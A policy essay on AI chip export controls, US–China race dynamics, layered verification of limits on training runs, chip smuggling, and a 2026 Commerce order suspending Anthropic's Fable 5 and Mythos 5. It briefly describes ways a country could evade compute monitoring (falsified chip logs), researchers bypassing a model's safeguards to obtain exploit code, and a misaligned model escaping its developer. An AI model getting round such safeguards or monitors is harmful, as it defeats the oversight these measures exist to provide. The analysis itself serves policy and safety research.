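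Controls on chips can still delay a reckless developer. The leading developers use the same improvements, along with far more chips, so they should reach each dangerous ability before anyone with 625 H100s does. Governments and companies then have a few years to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model can find or by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But the delay is temporary. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to lower its thresholds every year, which would bring more and more ordinary users under the rules.

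### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic hopes that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would give American companies time to test their models properly. Export controls can help create that lead by making chips scarcer in China, and location checks would make smuggling harder. But none of the chip bills requires companies to spend the extra time on safety.

A lead over China would also not be enough to let one American company slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped for six months to study a worrying model, it might still be ahead of DeepSeek, but it would fall behind OpenAI and Google. The American companies would have to slow down together, which would require either a law or an agreement among themselves.

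*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading American companies fell short of their safety commitments and rushed out products. These companies were ahead of their Chinese competitors at the time. They might have behaved even worse with China closer behind, but they did not use their lead to be more careful, as the argument requires them to do.

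Politicians have also used the lead as a reason not to regulate. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists seem to have turned Congress against AI regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give away America's advantage. The Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals at about the same time. If legislators value a lead mainly because it lets America win, they will be reluctant to give up any of it for safety.

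### Do the controls make the race worse?

Critics of the controls say that they intensify the race between the United States and China. China's government sees the United States trying to keep it from a technology that American companies call decisive, so it has strong reason to hurry and less reason to trust any American proposal to slow down. O'Gara and colleagues describe this kind of suspicion among AI developers, who all race ahead because each fears that the others are breaking the rules, leaving everyone less safe.

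The controls did not start the race, however. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a 2017 plan, five years before the first general export rule on AI chips. Unrestricted sales might not ease the race either. If Amodei is right that closely matched countries race hardest, selling China millions of chips would intensify it.

Both arguments are plausible and may both be true, since controls could make China try harder while also slowing it down. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, though this matters a great deal.

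The controls matter, and what American officials say about them probably does too. The US government could present them as temporary, and offer to relax them if China accepted checks on large training runs. The companies and politicians who support the controls have mostly said that the controls will help America win, which gives China nothing to negotiate about.

### Verifying a limit on training

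Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until it was safer to do so. Each would want proof that the other was complying, because a country that stopped alone could fall behind and gain little safety. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that what a country says about its known data centres is true, and that it has declared all its data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

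The paper is about the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the 10,000 H100s would be well within its scope. If their owner declared that they had only been running a chatbot, inspectors could test the claim in six ways, which the paper calls layers:

1. Security features built into the chips keep a log of what they ran, and inspectors analyse it without seeing the company's secrets.
2. Devices on the cables between the chips copy some of the traffic, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
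3. Sensors such as power meters show roughly how much computing the chips did. Separate trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results and accounts for the total.
4. Employees can report violations through a protected whistleblower programme.
5. Inspectors interview the staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Each country's intelligence agencies look for evidence of cheating.

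The layers are supposed to be largely independent, so a country that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. For example, a company could falsify its logs to show 10,000 H100s as idle, but under heavy load those chips draw roughly 12 megawatts, and the company would struggle to explain the power meter's reading. The meter could not distinguish training from running a busy chatbot, so inspectors would need the network traffic or the repeated calculations to tell which it was.

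If countries agreed to switch off their largest clusters completely, power meters and satellite pictures might be nearly enough to verify compliance. But any likely agreement would let companies keep serving their users, and verifying it would require a reliable way to see what the chips are computing.

Verification is the least developed part of controlling computing power. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined countries could get around the chip-based and device-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues also caution that counting operations may not measure how dangerous a model is. Inspectors could prove that every training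 run had stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still miss a dangerous model, especially as methods improve.

Location checks would help inspectors find undeclared data centres. If a register listed every advanced chip and most chips responded regularly to location checks, inspectors could concentrate on those that did not. Smuggling makes this harder every year. By CNAS's median estimate, smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, enough to fill 14 clusters of 10,000. Avellar and Grunewald note that diverted chips are hard to trace or recover. Stopping smuggling now would therefore help a later agreement, even if it did not affect who leads in AI.

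Checking the chips on the register is not enough. Nuclear inspectors once relied heavily on visits to facilities that countries had declared, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began collecting much broader information about each country. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to do the same, for example by looking at chip factories, electricity supplies and construction sites.

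### Whether export enforcement builds the tools

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a good place to develop landmark servers, chip registers and trained auditors. BIS needs to know where chips are anyway, so these would be useful immediately, and engineers would learn how the systems fail. If governments later wanted an agreement, they could start with equipment that had been running for years. O'Gara and colleagues argue that changes to chips take years to reach the market, so researchers who wait until a crisis to start will be too late.

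A crisis could also come quickly. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to fast international cooperation, even between enemies. Negotiators responding to an AI crisis that quickly would use whatever tools already worked.

This is a good argument for location checks and a weaker one for the rest. The Chip Security Act once included a study of workload verification, which could have been a first step toward seeing what chips compute. Without that study, the bill provides practice only in locating chips, which is easier, and omits the question of what they compute, which an agreement depends on. Smugglers are also easier to defend against than governments, which can open up chips in a laboratory and order their engineers to keep quiet.

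Chipmakers like workload verification less than one might expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could confirm how exported chips were being used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. O'Gara and colleagues agree in principle but think governments would have to be extremely confident before relaxing any controls. Nvidia's lack of interest is understandable, because it would take on a definite cost now for extra sales that Washington might never allow.

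China's attitude is a bigger obstacle. Its officials know location checks as an American invention for catching Chinese buyers. China would not accept a treaty in which Nvidia's servers reported to the US Commerce Department. Baker and colleagues instead envisage devices that both sides have examined and small computing centres that both sides guard. They also recommend that any mechanism that can punish a violation should act only when several parties approve.

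Countries may still accept a verification method that has been used coercively. Avellar and Grunewald mention two uses of fixed cameras. Nuclear inspectors routinely use them in countries that have accepted inspection by treaty, and the United Nations also installed them at missile test sites in Iraq, which had little choice after losing a war. Countries kept accepting the cameras because they could see who ran them and under what rules. They could come to accept location checks too if the United States let somebody else run the servers and allowed checks on its own chips, but none of the bills provides for either.

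In the long run, Chinese chipmaking may matter more than Chinese suspicion. Economists and officials still disagree about whether the controls speed it up, but a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes will never respond to an American landmark server. A forecast that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output in 2027 at 2 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by processing performance. If Nvidia sells 1.3 million chips a quarter, even that small share is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia chips a year, enough for ten clusters of 10,000. Ten clusters that nobody can see would be a serious problem for an agreement on training runs. Export controls on chipmaking machines would slow Chinese production, but China would eventually have to agree to checks on its own chips.

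### The order against Anthropic's models

The common complaint that export controls restrain foreigners but leave American developers free to do as they like is only partly true, as the Trump administration showed in June 2026.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short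 notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department used the same kind of private letter that it had sent Nvidia about the A100 in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that such letters are fairly common in the chip trade, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that it was also new for Commerce to treat the model itself as a controlled item and its use over the internet as an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology. Even the diffusion rule did not restrict such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

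The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not publish the letter or its evidence, so outsiders had little basis for disputing it.

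On June 26 Commerce let certain partners, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside computing power for government tests. Michael Aaron Cody argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one model while others can do similar things. That difficulty probably explains part of the reversal. But the government also got concessions it didn't have three weeks earlier, so it may have considered the order a success.

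OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a general release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice, although a June 2 executive order said it imposed no licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such releases in August, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October that the framework was still unpublished.

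The government can use export powers against American developers within hours and without a vote in Congress. Here it used them to restrict the sale of a finished model to foreigners, but the letter did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to use Mythos 5, improve it or train something more powerful. If the danger is a misaligned model that escapes from the company that built it, an order like this comes too late and restricts the wrong people. Export law offers no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model in Texas for American customers.

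The episode also showed how such a power could go wrong. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls what happened "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without a published standard. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have treated another company's model the same way.

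A government that can switch off a company's chips could do it for safety, for bargaining power or out of spite, and the company would have trouble proving the motive. Anyone designing a chip register or a remote shutdown should take this risk seriously. Baker and colleagues' rule that several parties must approve any punishment makes as much sense within one country as between two.

### Safety groups and China hawks

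Groups that worry about AI catastrophes have supported nearly all of the chip bills but have seldom mentioned catastrophe when doing so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act cited Chinese hypersonic missiles, surveillance of Uyghurs, American chips in Russian weapons, and keeping America ahead, but did not mention engineered pathogens, loss of control or extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) cited smuggling and the factory capacity that Chinese orders would use up.

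Congress seems to have acted for the same reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the Super Micro indictment, and Scott backed all three chip measures after the reports about Huang and Megaspeed. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a surge of anti-Nvidia feeling in both parties. No alarming safety test or laboratory warning affected the bills as much. Some legislators also wanted to take back power over exports from the president. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation described the GAIN AI Act that way to Axios in *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

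After meeting privately with Amodei in February 2026, Warren said they had discussed both AI safety and keeping advanced chips in the United States, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). This is weak evidence that the meeting influenced her, since she had already been fighting Nvidia's sales to China for months. Arguments about catastrophe seem to have benefited from existing concern about China and done little to create it.

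People worried about AI catastrophe had more influence on the contents of the bills than on the votes. When legislators wanted to act against smuggling, these people had a proposal ready, having worked out how location checks could function and what they would cost. Grunewald helped produce the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips that supporters of the Chip Security Act quote, and O'Gara's co-authors include researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

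They also gained allies that warnings about extinction could not have attracted. In August 2026 three right-leaning organisations, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked House leaders to keep all three chip measures in the defence bill, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. With supporters like these, Nvidia's attempt to present the bills as the work of "doomers" was unlikely to succeed.

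Safety groups argued for chip controls in ways that do not fit well with their own fears. The Action Fund wrote that each chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms, and that location checks would let American companies export more. Both claims may be true, but someone who thinks American companies could build an uncontrollable AI should not be reassured that those companies will have more chips. A senator who has heard for two years that the country must stay ahead of China may also ask why it should now slow down.

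The alliance also comes with policies that have nothing to do with compute. In October 2026, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger rules for AI, published a platform that proposes both export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Keeping foreign researchers out would not reveal who has large clusters, and it could make cooperation with other countries harder.

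The bargain was probably worth making, because location checks would be useful for almost any later policy and safety groups could not have got them on their own. But the two sides ultimately want different things from China. Many of the safety researchers hope for an agreement under which the United States and China both open their largest data centres to checks. A politician who voted for location checks in order to beat China has no obvious reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.
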